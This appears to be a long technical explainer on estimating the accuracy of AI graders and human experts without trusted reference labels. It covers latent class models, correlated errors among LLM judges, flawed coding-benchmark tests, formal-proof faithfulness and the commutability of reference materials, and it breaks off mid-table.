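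A cheaper way to use AI in estimating a pass rate may be to select which outputs the experts label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. In repeated simulated audits with 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. This worked even if the model's confidence didn't match its accuracy, because the labels alone determined the estimate. Sampling the same number from every group, which gives too much weight to rare low-confidence answers when labels are scarce, raised the error to 4.56 points.

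## Estimating accuracy when no rater is trusted

Correcting a grader's measured accuracy for the experts' mistakes requires knowing how often the experts are wrong. Statisticians can estimate this without better experts, using how often the raters agree with each other. Medical researchers have used this method for decades to evaluate tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly, and AI researchers now apply it to panels of graders. The method assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they aren't.

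### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose two physicians independently judge the same answers, and each is right with probability *a*, on acceptable and unacceptable answers alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

which gives

*a* = (1 ± √(2*A* − 1))/2

Suppose two physicians answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with the same probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree on 68% of answers, *a* is either 80% or 20%, and one has to assume that they beat chance to choose the larger value. Pairs of physicians in HealthBench agreed about 78% of the time, which would make each of them right about 87% of the time if they met these conditions.

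A third physician allows the accuracies to differ. For physicians 1 and 2,

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

and the other two pairs give similar equations. Suppose physicians 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The solution is that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Physician 1 comes out best because she agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other.

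### Latent class models

Raters usually make mistakes at different rates on good and bad outputs, so each needs a sensitivity *s* and a false-acceptance rate *α*. The share of acceptable outputs, *θ*, is also unknown. If the raters' errors are conditionally independent, the probability of a particular set of verdicts from *K* raters is

*P*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ) = *θ* ∏ *s*ⱼ^*y*ⱼ (1 − *s*ⱼ)^(1 − *y*ⱼ) + (1 − *θ*) ∏ *α*ⱼ^*y*ⱼ (1 − *α*ⱼ)^(1 − *y*ⱼ)

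where *y*ⱼ is 1 if rater *j* accepts and 0 if not. The first term covers acceptable outputs and the second covers unacceptable ones. Statisticians call this a latent class model, because nobody observes which class an output belongs to.

Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three false-acceptance rates and *θ*. Two raters would give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates would fit equally well. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one solution, apart from the mirror image in which everyone is usually wrong.

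Dawid and Skene published the standard way of fitting such a model in 1979. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each output a provisional probability of being acceptable, such as the share of raters who accepted it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate *θ* and each rater's error rates. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an acceptable output and 0.3 of an unacceptable one.
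3. Use the error rates to recalculate each output's probability with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The resulting labels can differ from the majority vote. Suppose 80% of answers are acceptable, and two lenient physicians each accept 80% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. A third, more careful one accepts 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If the lenient two accept an answer and the third rejects it, step 3 compares 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.026 for "acceptable" with 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.048 for "unacceptable". The answer has only a 35% chance of being acceptable, despite the 2–1 vote in its favour.

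The method still needs a way to reject the mirror-image solution. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority votes. This relies on the same assumption as before, that raters are right more often than not.

### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters are enough if they judge two groups of outputs with different shares of acceptable ones. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, which makes six. The unknowns are also six: two sensitivities, two false-acceptance rates and a value of *θ* for each group. Suppose two physicians judge answers from the old and new versions of the hospital's chatbot:

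| Version | Physician 1 accepts | Physician 2 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 76% | 66% | 58% |
| Old | 55% | 45% | 37% |

If the two physicians' verdicts on the new version were unrelated, both would accept 76% × 66%, or about 50%, of its answers. They both accept about 8 percentage points more than that, and this excess equals *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*₁*J*₂, where *J* is a physician's sensitivity minus their false-acceptance rate. The old version gives a similar equation. Each physician's acceptance rate also falls by 21 points from the new version to the old, which equals the fall in *θ* multiplied by that physician's *J*. Apart from the mirror image, only one set of values fits all these figures. In that solution, 80% of the new version's answers and 50% of the old version's are acceptable. Physician 1 accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and physician 2 accepts 80%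 and 10%.

The calculation assumes that each physician has the same error rates on both versions. That assumption would be risky for graders, since the grader in Fiedler's biology test accepted 99% of one model's correct answers and 75% of another's. It would be no safer if the groups were two medical topics and the physicians knew one better.

### What happens when every expert is misled

In the earlier example of shared error, each expert was 80% accurate because they were wrong on the 10% of outputs that misled everyone and right on 8/9 of the rest. Two such experts agree on all the misleading outputs and on (8/9)² + (1/9)², or about 80%, of the others, so their overall agreement is 82%. The two-rater formula converts this to an accuracy of 90%, which implies an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%.

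Adding a third expert doesn't reveal the mistake. If half the outputs are acceptable, all eight patterns of verdicts occur exactly as often as they would with three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time. The model estimates seven unknowns from seven independent frequencies, so no data remain to test its assumptions. It gives unanimous verdicts a 99.9% chance of being right, but only 86% of them are.

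Five experts supply 31 independent frequencies for 11 unknowns, so in principle an analyst could notice that something is wrong:

| Vote among five experts | What happens when 10% of outputs mislead everyone | Prediction for independent experts who are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| 4–1 | 31.3% | 32.6% |
| 3–2 | 8.8% | 7.9% |

With 1,000 outputs, random variation would usually hide differences this small.

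The model's 90% estimate measures how often each expert votes the way the group leans. The group leans towards the truth on 90% of outputs and towards the shared mistake on the misleading 10%. Each expert votes with the group on all of the misleading outputs and on 8/9 of the rest (80% of all outputs), which adds up to 90%.

This is a general problem with latent classes, because the model sorts outputs into whichever two classes best explain the agreement among raters, whether or not those classes correspond to medical acceptability. If physicians and graders all liked confident prose, the classes might be "sounds confident" and "sounds hesitant". *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* warns that if diagnostic tests do not all respond to the same disease state, the latent variable may differ from one study to the next.

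### The cost of allowing for dependence

The obvious remedy is to add terms that allow the raters' errors to be related, but each new term is another unknown. Letting every pair of raters have related errors, separately for good and bad outputs, adds two unknowns per pair:

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, independent errors | 7 | 7 |
| Two raters, two groups, independent errors | 6 | 6 |
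| Three raters, related errors in every pair | 7 | 13 |
| Four raters, related errors in every pair | 15 | 21 |
| Five raters, related errors in every pair | 31 | 31 |

Even with five raters, the last design leaves no information for testing its assumptions. It also ignores any mistakes shared by three or more raters that dependence between pairs of raters doesn't explain.

Analysts therefore have to assume a simpler form of dependence, and the data may not show which form is right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a perfect reference, and cites studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit is thus weak evidence that the estimated error rates are right.

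Knowledge of how the tests work can help. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analysed five tests for a common cause of food poisoning in 623 patients. The usual reference, growing the bacteria from a stool sample, misses some infections because the bacteria are fragile. The others were a DNA test and three immunological tests, which detect the bacteria's antigens and so might fail on the same patients. The researchers compared three models:

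| Model | Patients negative on all five tests (522 observed) | Patients positive on all five tests (41 observed) | Improvement in Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 519.6 | 34.2 | – |
| Dependence among all five tests | 521.2 | 42.4 | 17.6 |
| Dependence among the immunological tests only | 522.1 | 40.2 | 29.6 |

The third model had the best Akaike score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It estimated the sensitivity of the usual reference at 82%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 90%. It was the only model to pass the goodness-of-fit tests, though narrowly, and two pairs of diagnostic tests still showed signs of dependence. Only 10 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred in at least three patients, which left little data for checking how the diagnostic tests' errors were related, and a vendor with 200 labelled answers would have even less.

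*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about how graders' verdicts depend on each other, their agreement is consistent with any share of acceptable outputs from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the verdicts could be unrelated to the truth but related to each other in exactly the way observed, which would reproduce the data perfectly. This holds however many graders there are and however often each is asked. Assuming that good outputs get at least as many acceptances as bad ones doesn't help, because they could still get equally many.

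### A test on three language models

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also report data that show how the simple latent class model performs on real graders. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each judged whether 1,000 responses were toxic, and experts had settled on a label for each response. Sensitivity here means the share of toxic responses that a grader flags. The paper doesn't fit a model with independent errors, but it gives the frequencies of all eight patterns, which are enough to solve for the seven unknowns:

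| | Measured against the experts' labels | Inferred from agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-4: sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 87% | 97%, 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo: sensitivity, specificity | 66%, 85% | 87%, 92% |
| Claude-2: sensitivity, specificity | 35%, 86% | 43%, 89% |

The inferred values reproduce the eight frequencies exactly, yet they put the toxic share 14 points too low. Sampling error on 1,000 responses is only a few points, so it can't easily explain the gap. The graders' errors are related. All three graders missed 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% if their errors were independent, and all three wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless responses, compared with about 0.3%. The model can't account for these shared misses, so it counts most of the toxic responses that all three graders missed as harmless and estimates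 that the graders caught nearly all the rest.

### How much graders' errors overlap

More recent graders from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI datasets. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 human labels. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of graders and converted the average, *φ*, into an effective number of independent votes:

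*n*ₑ = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of graders. On the main dataset *φ* was 0.39, so nine graders were worth 2.18 independent ones. The formula can never exceed 1/*φ*, which is about 2.6, so even a hundred graders with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three.

All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent graders with the same individual error rates. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote on this dataset, at 70.7%, and slightly better on another, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Even weighting the graders by their measured accuracy improved on the majority vote only slightly, from 72.0% to 72.2%.

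Some of the overlap in the graders' errors may reflect legitimate disagreement among people. If people split 55–45 on an item and all nine graders side with the minority, the calculation counts nine related errors. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine graders were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. All the tasks involved choosing from a few fixed options, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for open-ended outputs.

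Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were worth 1.41 independent graders between them on RewardBench. In this benchmark and in PKU-SafeRLHF, graders choose the better of two responses. From the graders' average accuracy and error correlation, one can work out how often two of them would agree, and then what accuracy the two-rater formula would infer:

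| Graders | Benchmark | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Five small open-weight models | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 77% |
| Five small open-weight models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 80% |

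The second row is the most worrying, because the formula would report an error rate of 9% when the measured rate is 29%.

However, these measurements depend on the benchmarks' own labels. If a label is wrong, every grader that answers correctly is marked wrong on that item. Suppose that 5% of RewardBench's labels were wrong and that the three frontier graders were each wrong 3.3% of the time, independently of one another. Their measured accuracy would be 92% and their error correlation 0.56, both matching the observed values. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in their main panel, but that panel consisted of weaker models, whose many errors of their own would hide the effect. Label errors probably aren't the whole explanation, because a 5% rate would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.1 between frontier and open-weight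 graders, more than the 0.07 observed. Still, measuring how much of a panel's agreement is shared error requires reference labels that are more accurate than the panel.

It is also hard to guess which graders share errors. The campylobacter researchers could group tests by what they detect, but grouping graders by developer works poorly. Kohli found only slightly higher correlations within model families than between them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such patterns to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, which connect nearly all models. It therefore models the dependence among graders directly instead of grouping them.

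### Ranking models without reference labels

Some researchers use graders' comparisons to rank outputs or models instead of estimating how many outputs are acceptable. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that *i* beats *j* is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ))

where *q* is a quality score. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability parameter for each grader and estimates the scores and reliabilities together, without human labels. On benchmarks of generated text, this gave better rankings than averaging the graders' preferences.

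The reliability parameters correlated strongly with graders' consistency, or how rarely they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Consistency helps detect careless graders, but a grader that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. If most of the panel had this habit, the method would rank answers partly by length and give the most weight to the graders that most reliably preferred longer ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also estimates each grader's reliability from comparisons. It assumes that graders' errors are conditionally independent and leaves shared biases to future work.

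### What has to come from outside

Testing experts on a few outputs whose correct verdicts are known by some other means can reveal errors that all the experts share, which their agreement rate can't show. If 10% of outputs mislead every expert, a random sample of 30 verified outputs has a 96% chance of including at least one misleading output. With 100 verified outputs, a vendor would estimate each expert's accuracy at about 80%, with a standard error of 4 points, and could see that the 90% inferred from agreement was too high.

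One grader's error rates are enough to bound the share of toxic responses, however the graders depend on one another. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses in the toxicity data. If it flags at least 79.5% of toxic responses, the toxic share is at most 0.562/0.795, or 71%. If it clears at least 87.1% of harmless ones, the share is at least (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871, or 50%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer found that adding the other two graders' error rates didn't narrow this range. Using only the number of graders that flagged each response, and not which ones, widened it to between 35% and 73%.

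Verified items can also make weak graders useful. A grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once someone knows to reverse its verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that when labelled data were available to calibrate the combined verdict, keeping every grader gave better probability estimates than keeping only the five most accurate. The experiments used half of each benchmark's labels for calibration, which may be more than a hospital could obtain.

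With fewer labels, estimating each grader's reliability usually works better than learning what every combination of verdicts means. Seven graders who accept or reject can produce 128 combinations, and 200 labels would leave many of them with one example or none. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the two approaches on four benchmarks with different numbers of labels. The simpler models, which estimate each grader's reliability, had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11. These models can miss mistakes that occur only when particular graders agree, and finding those mistakes takes more labels.

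Without verified items, one can instead choose raters whose errors have different causes. The stool culture fails when bacteria die before they can grow, while an immunological test might react to the wrong protein, so there is little reason for both to fail on the same patient. Hossain and colleagues got some of this benefit by adding the five open-weight graders to six frontier ones, which raised the panel's effective size from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because many of the added graders were weaker.

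For medical advice, a pharmacist who checks every dose against a current database would probably make different mistakes from a physician who relies on memory. A second physician from the same hospital, or a grader trained on the first physician's verdicts, would be more likely to share the first physician's mistakes. A vendor can test whether two raters' errors are independent if it has some items with verified answers. If the physician and the grader each err on 10% of 200 such items, they should both err on about 2 of them if their errors are independent, so 10 joint errors would be strong evidence that their mistakes are related.

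## References that do not rest on expert opinion

Verified outputs would expose the physicians' shared mistakes. Some kinds of output can be verified by running a program, checking a proof or waiting to see what happens. One can also build an item so that its correct verdict is known in advance. All of these references produce some wrong labels, and a grader that does well on them may still do badly on ordinary medical advice.

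### Executable tests

If the output is a program, a developer can run it and compare the results with the expected ones. The verdict depends on what the program does, and the check takes almost no effort to repeat. But someone still has to choose the test inputs and decide what should come out, and mistakes in either produce wrong labels.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has both kinds of mistake. It consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each with a description of a problem and the project's code at the time. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds if it makes certain failing tests pass, which usually come from the developers' own solution, and doesn't break anything that worked before.

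Wrong patches can pass when the tests cover too little. One SWE-bench task concerns seaborn, a plotting package that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to *x* and *y*. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the test only uses data in which both *x* and *y* are missing, and that an incorrect patch passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for Django, a web framework, that fixes the visible symptom and passes every test but leaves out a necessary change to code that processes web addresses.

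*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to measure how common this is. One attempt, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 of the patches failed. On newly generated tests, 260 of the 877 behaved differently from the developers' solution. The researchers inspected 77 of these 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Differences in behaviour are easy to detect, but deciding whether they matter requires human judgement about what the program was supposed to do.

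Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
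|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for unrequested functions | 18.8% | The description covers one bug and the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked from those its model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if every task outside the audit was sound. Selecting tasks this way is good for finding tests that are too strict but poor at finding tests that are too lenient, because when a test accepts wrong patches, the model appears to have solved the task.

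OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter chose 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the other 445 tasks did not get this closer review. The engineers and agents differed most on tests that check too little, which engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and agents for 4.1%.

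The error rates of these tests therefore rest on expert opinion. The engineers had an easier question than the hospital's physicians, since anyone can check whether a test requires a name that the description omits, but they disagreed with the agents about dozens of tasks.

Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but it can also reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (Wu et al., 2026) generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and then finding tests that reject them. In 53 of the 500 tasks, it found new tests that depended on peculiarities of the developers' solution, and it revised or removed them. The final set of tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (about 20%), but some of the rejected patches may be correct if any of the new tests are wrong.

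Tests are still useful for checking experts, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Earlier researchers had labelled 257 of 638 patches for Java programs correct. Generated tests flagged 16 of those 257 as possibly wrong, and closer inspection showed that ten were wrong and six were correct. A second panel of experts might have repeated some of the ten mistakes.

Passing the tests can also be the wrong thing to measure. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 patches by AI models released up to late 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some objections were about bugs and others about style, which the tests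 do not check.

The maintainers are a noisy reference too. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the false-acceptance rate set to zero. If maintainers also accepted 10% of the patches they should reject, the corrected rate would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

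### Formal proofs

Mathematical problems with a single exact answer are easy to mark, but the stored answer can be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with fixed answers.

A program can check a formal proof without a stored answer. The statement and the proof are written in a language such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Once the formal version exists, checking it takes little effort and is very reliable. Most of the effort goes into translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. Translation also carries most of the risk, because the program checks only the statement it receives, which may not be the one the mathematician meant.

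*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its boundary points.) A faithful Lean version has to say that the set isn't empty, because without that condition the statement is false and can't be proved. A more dangerous version swaps the order of two phrases and says that, for every point in the set, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because each point's value is at least as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed might think it established the original theorem.

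Someone therefore still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean translations faithful. Language models had agreed that 46 were faithful, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of those. Further work in Lean later showed that the reviewers and the models were both wrong about one of the 44, because the Lean version assumes a stronger kind of convergence than the original does.

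Translation errors may also be more common when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't process such a step, so the software revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. Labels made this way would be least reliable on bad outputs, where a grader most needs checking.

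How well OpenAI's recent mathematical results have been verified can depend on which parts someone has formalised. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof written by the same model. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, had Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

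The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. It also revised 14 others, for reasons that included problems with statements and hypotheses as well as proofs, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean would normally catch a sign error that invalidates a proof, but Mint doesn't mention whether the three manuscripts had Lean versions. Anyone using the collection to test a grader of mathematical proofs would need to know, for each manuscript, whether Lean had checked the main theorem and whether a mathematician had compared the Lean statement with the English one.

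### Observed outcomes

Sometimes events reveal an answer that experts can only estimate. A laboratory can measure whether a compound kills bacteria, a hospital can see whether a patient recovers, and anyone can check a forecast of next year's inflation once the official figure comes out. The main drawbacks are the delay and, for laboratory work, the need to run an experiment.

Laboratory results are the most direct of these, but they can also be wrong. Stool culture for food poisoning, for example, was estimated to miss nearly a fifth of infections. A result may also be only part of the answer, since a compound that kills bacteria in a dish can still be useless as a drug.

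A patient's recovery says much less about a particular answer, because many patients recover after bad advice and some get worse after good advice. Suppose 95% of patients recover after acceptable advice and 85% after unacceptable advice. Treated as a verdict on the advice, recovery has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 85%, so Youden's *J* is only 0.10. If 80% of answers are acceptable, 93% of patients will recover. To estimate the 80% as precisely as 200 perfect labels would, the vendor would need

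0.93 × 0.07/(0.10 × 0.028)²

or roughly 8,000 patients, even if it somehow knew the two recovery rates exactly.

The hospital would also see a biased sample of outcomes. It can't let patients follow advice that its physicians consider dangerous, so it would mostly observe what happens after advice they had accepted. This could reveal that the physicians accept some harmful advice, but not that they reject some good advice. Patients who are harmed may also go to another hospital, which would make the advice look safer than it was.

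A single forecast is hard to judge for a similar reason. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that didn't happen may have been exactly right. Forecasters are therefore usually scored on many questions, often with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 60%. The difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap of 0.01 to reach two standard errors. A vendor could use resolved forecasts to check how a grader ranks forecasters with long records, but not to check its grade for a single forecast.

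### Items with a known verdict

Test designers can avoid the wait by choosing a verdict first and writing an item to fit it. BLiMP, a test of English grammar for language models, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one sentence meant to be acceptable and the other not. Templates can produce many such pairs with little effort, but speakers don't always agree with the intended verdict.

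Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, looked at 348 BLiMP pairs for which about 20 crowd workers had each chosen the more natural sentence. On 19 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the workers chose the intended sentence. For example, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", the intended sentence, and "James is apt to flee from". Tang and Qu caution that such pairs need not be invalid, because the workers may speak different dialects or acceptability may be a matter of degree. Such results can also arise by chance. If 60% of speakers prefer the intended sentence, there is about a one-in-four chance that no more than half of 20 workers will choose it.

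They also tested whether language models could identify the unsupported labels. Three commercial models chose between the sentences, and each agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But the models identified only 9–20% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while a single person identified 47%. The models nearly always chose the intended label, which produces high agreement when most labels are right.

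Asking a model to rate each sentence separately caught more of the bad labels, but it also flagged many good ones. Among the pairs that people supported, the ones the main rating filter flagged were 18.9 percentage points harder for ten other language models than the ones it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore make the benchmark easier. A vendor that used one grader to clean the reference items for another could likewise delete the items that graders tend to get wrong.

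For medical advice, the vendor could plant errors in answers that its physicians had accepted, for example by multiplying a dose by ten. The vendor would know exactly what was wrong with each altered answer, but reviewers may consider some of the errors harmless, as with those that Farrow and colleagues inserted.

Planting errors also produces only bad answers. Nobody can construct an open-ended answer that is guaranteed to be acceptable, since it might contain a flaw that its author overlooked. Planted errors can therefore help estimate a grader's false-acceptance rate, but the vendor needs another source to estimate the grader's sensitivity.

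### Commutability

Even if every planted error were serious, a grader might catch them more easily than the errors chatbots make on their own. A tenfold overdose is easy to spot, while a chatbot's own mistakes may be omissions or outdated advice in fluent prose. Laboratory medicine has the same problem with its reference materials, and uses the term "commutability" for the property a good one needs.

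A reference material is commutable if the same amount of a substance in the material and in a routine sample produces the same response in different measuring systems (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025, *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*). Commutability holds only for particular pairs of measurement procedures, so a material can be commutable for two instruments but not for a third.

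Calibrating against a standard can make results wrong even when the standard's stated value is right. The World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus, a common virus, is a conventional calibrator, meaning that laboratories accept its value by agreement. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* found that one assay read about 2.5 times too low when laboratories diluted the standard in whole blood. Patient samples gave similar readings whether they were diluted in blood or plasma. If the standard contains 10,000 units and the assay reads 4,000, a laboratory that trusts the standard will multiply all its readings by 2.5. A patient whose sample was correctly read as 10,000 units will then get a result of 25,000.

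The same thing can happen to the vendor. Correcting its grader's 80% acceptance rate gave 73%, using the 40% false-acceptance rate measured on real answers. If the grader accepts only 10% of answers with planted errors, and the vendor uses that figure instead, the corrected rate becomes (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 82%. Even if every planted error is a genuine error, the correction moves the estimate up from 80%, when it should move down toward 73%.

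Wu and colleagues describe evidence of this from a study that retested nine programs that judge software patches, using 1,988 patches from a different repair tool. Programs that relied on similarity or had learned from earlier patches did worse on the new ones. The retest compared one kind of checkable output with another, and the gap between multiple-choice questions and medical advice could well be larger.

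Reference items may work better when they are made from real samples. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* (Lyle, Budd and colleagues, 2023) compares six tests for a protein that indicates iron deficiency. The tests differed by up to 208% on the same patients. Calibrating them with an artificially produced version of the protein reduced the range to 55.7%, and recalibrating with pooled human serum reduced it to 13.8% or 4.6%, depending on how the serum was prepared. The researchers suspect that the natural protein made the difference, but they applied the serum calibration mathematically and the other one on the instruments, which may also have affected the results. The equivalent for an AI grader would be to use mistakes that chatbots made and someone later confirmed, instead of invented ones.

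A shared reference also can't make instruments agree if they measure different things. *The feasibility of harmonizing gluten ELISA measurements* recalibrated several gluten tests with a common material. For one pair whose results were only weakly correlated, agreement fell from 78% to 28%. Two graders could diverge in the same way after a vendor calibrated both on planted factual errors, if one mainly checks facts and the other mainly responds to tone.

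### Testing commutability for a grader

To assess commutability, a laboratory measures the reference material and a set of patient samples with two procedures. For each, it calculates the bias, or the average difference between the procedures. It then compares the two biases:

*D* = *B*ᵣ − *B*ₛ

where *B*ᵣ is the bias on the reference material and *B*ₛ is the bias on patient samples. If the interval around *D* lies entirely within a limit set in advance, the material is commutable. If the interval lies entirely outside the limit, the material isn't commutable, and if it overlaps the limit, the result is inconclusive. An older method only asks whether the reference material falls within the scatter of the patient samples, which lets almost any material pass when the scatter is large.

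For the vendor, the two procedures are the grader and the physicians, and the real outputs take the place of patient samples. The vendor should compare how often the grader accepts answers that the physicians reject, rather than overall acceptance rates, which depend on the mix of good and bad answers. The grader's bias was 4 points on the 200 real answers, but with the same error rates it would be 17.5 points if half the answers were bad.

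It accepted 16 of the 40 real answers that the physicians rejected. Suppose the vendor also has 100 answers with planted errors, that the physicians reject all of them, and that it can tolerate a difference of 5 points:

| Planted errors the grader accepts | Difference from its 40% on real answers | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | −30 points | −46 to −14 | Not commutable |
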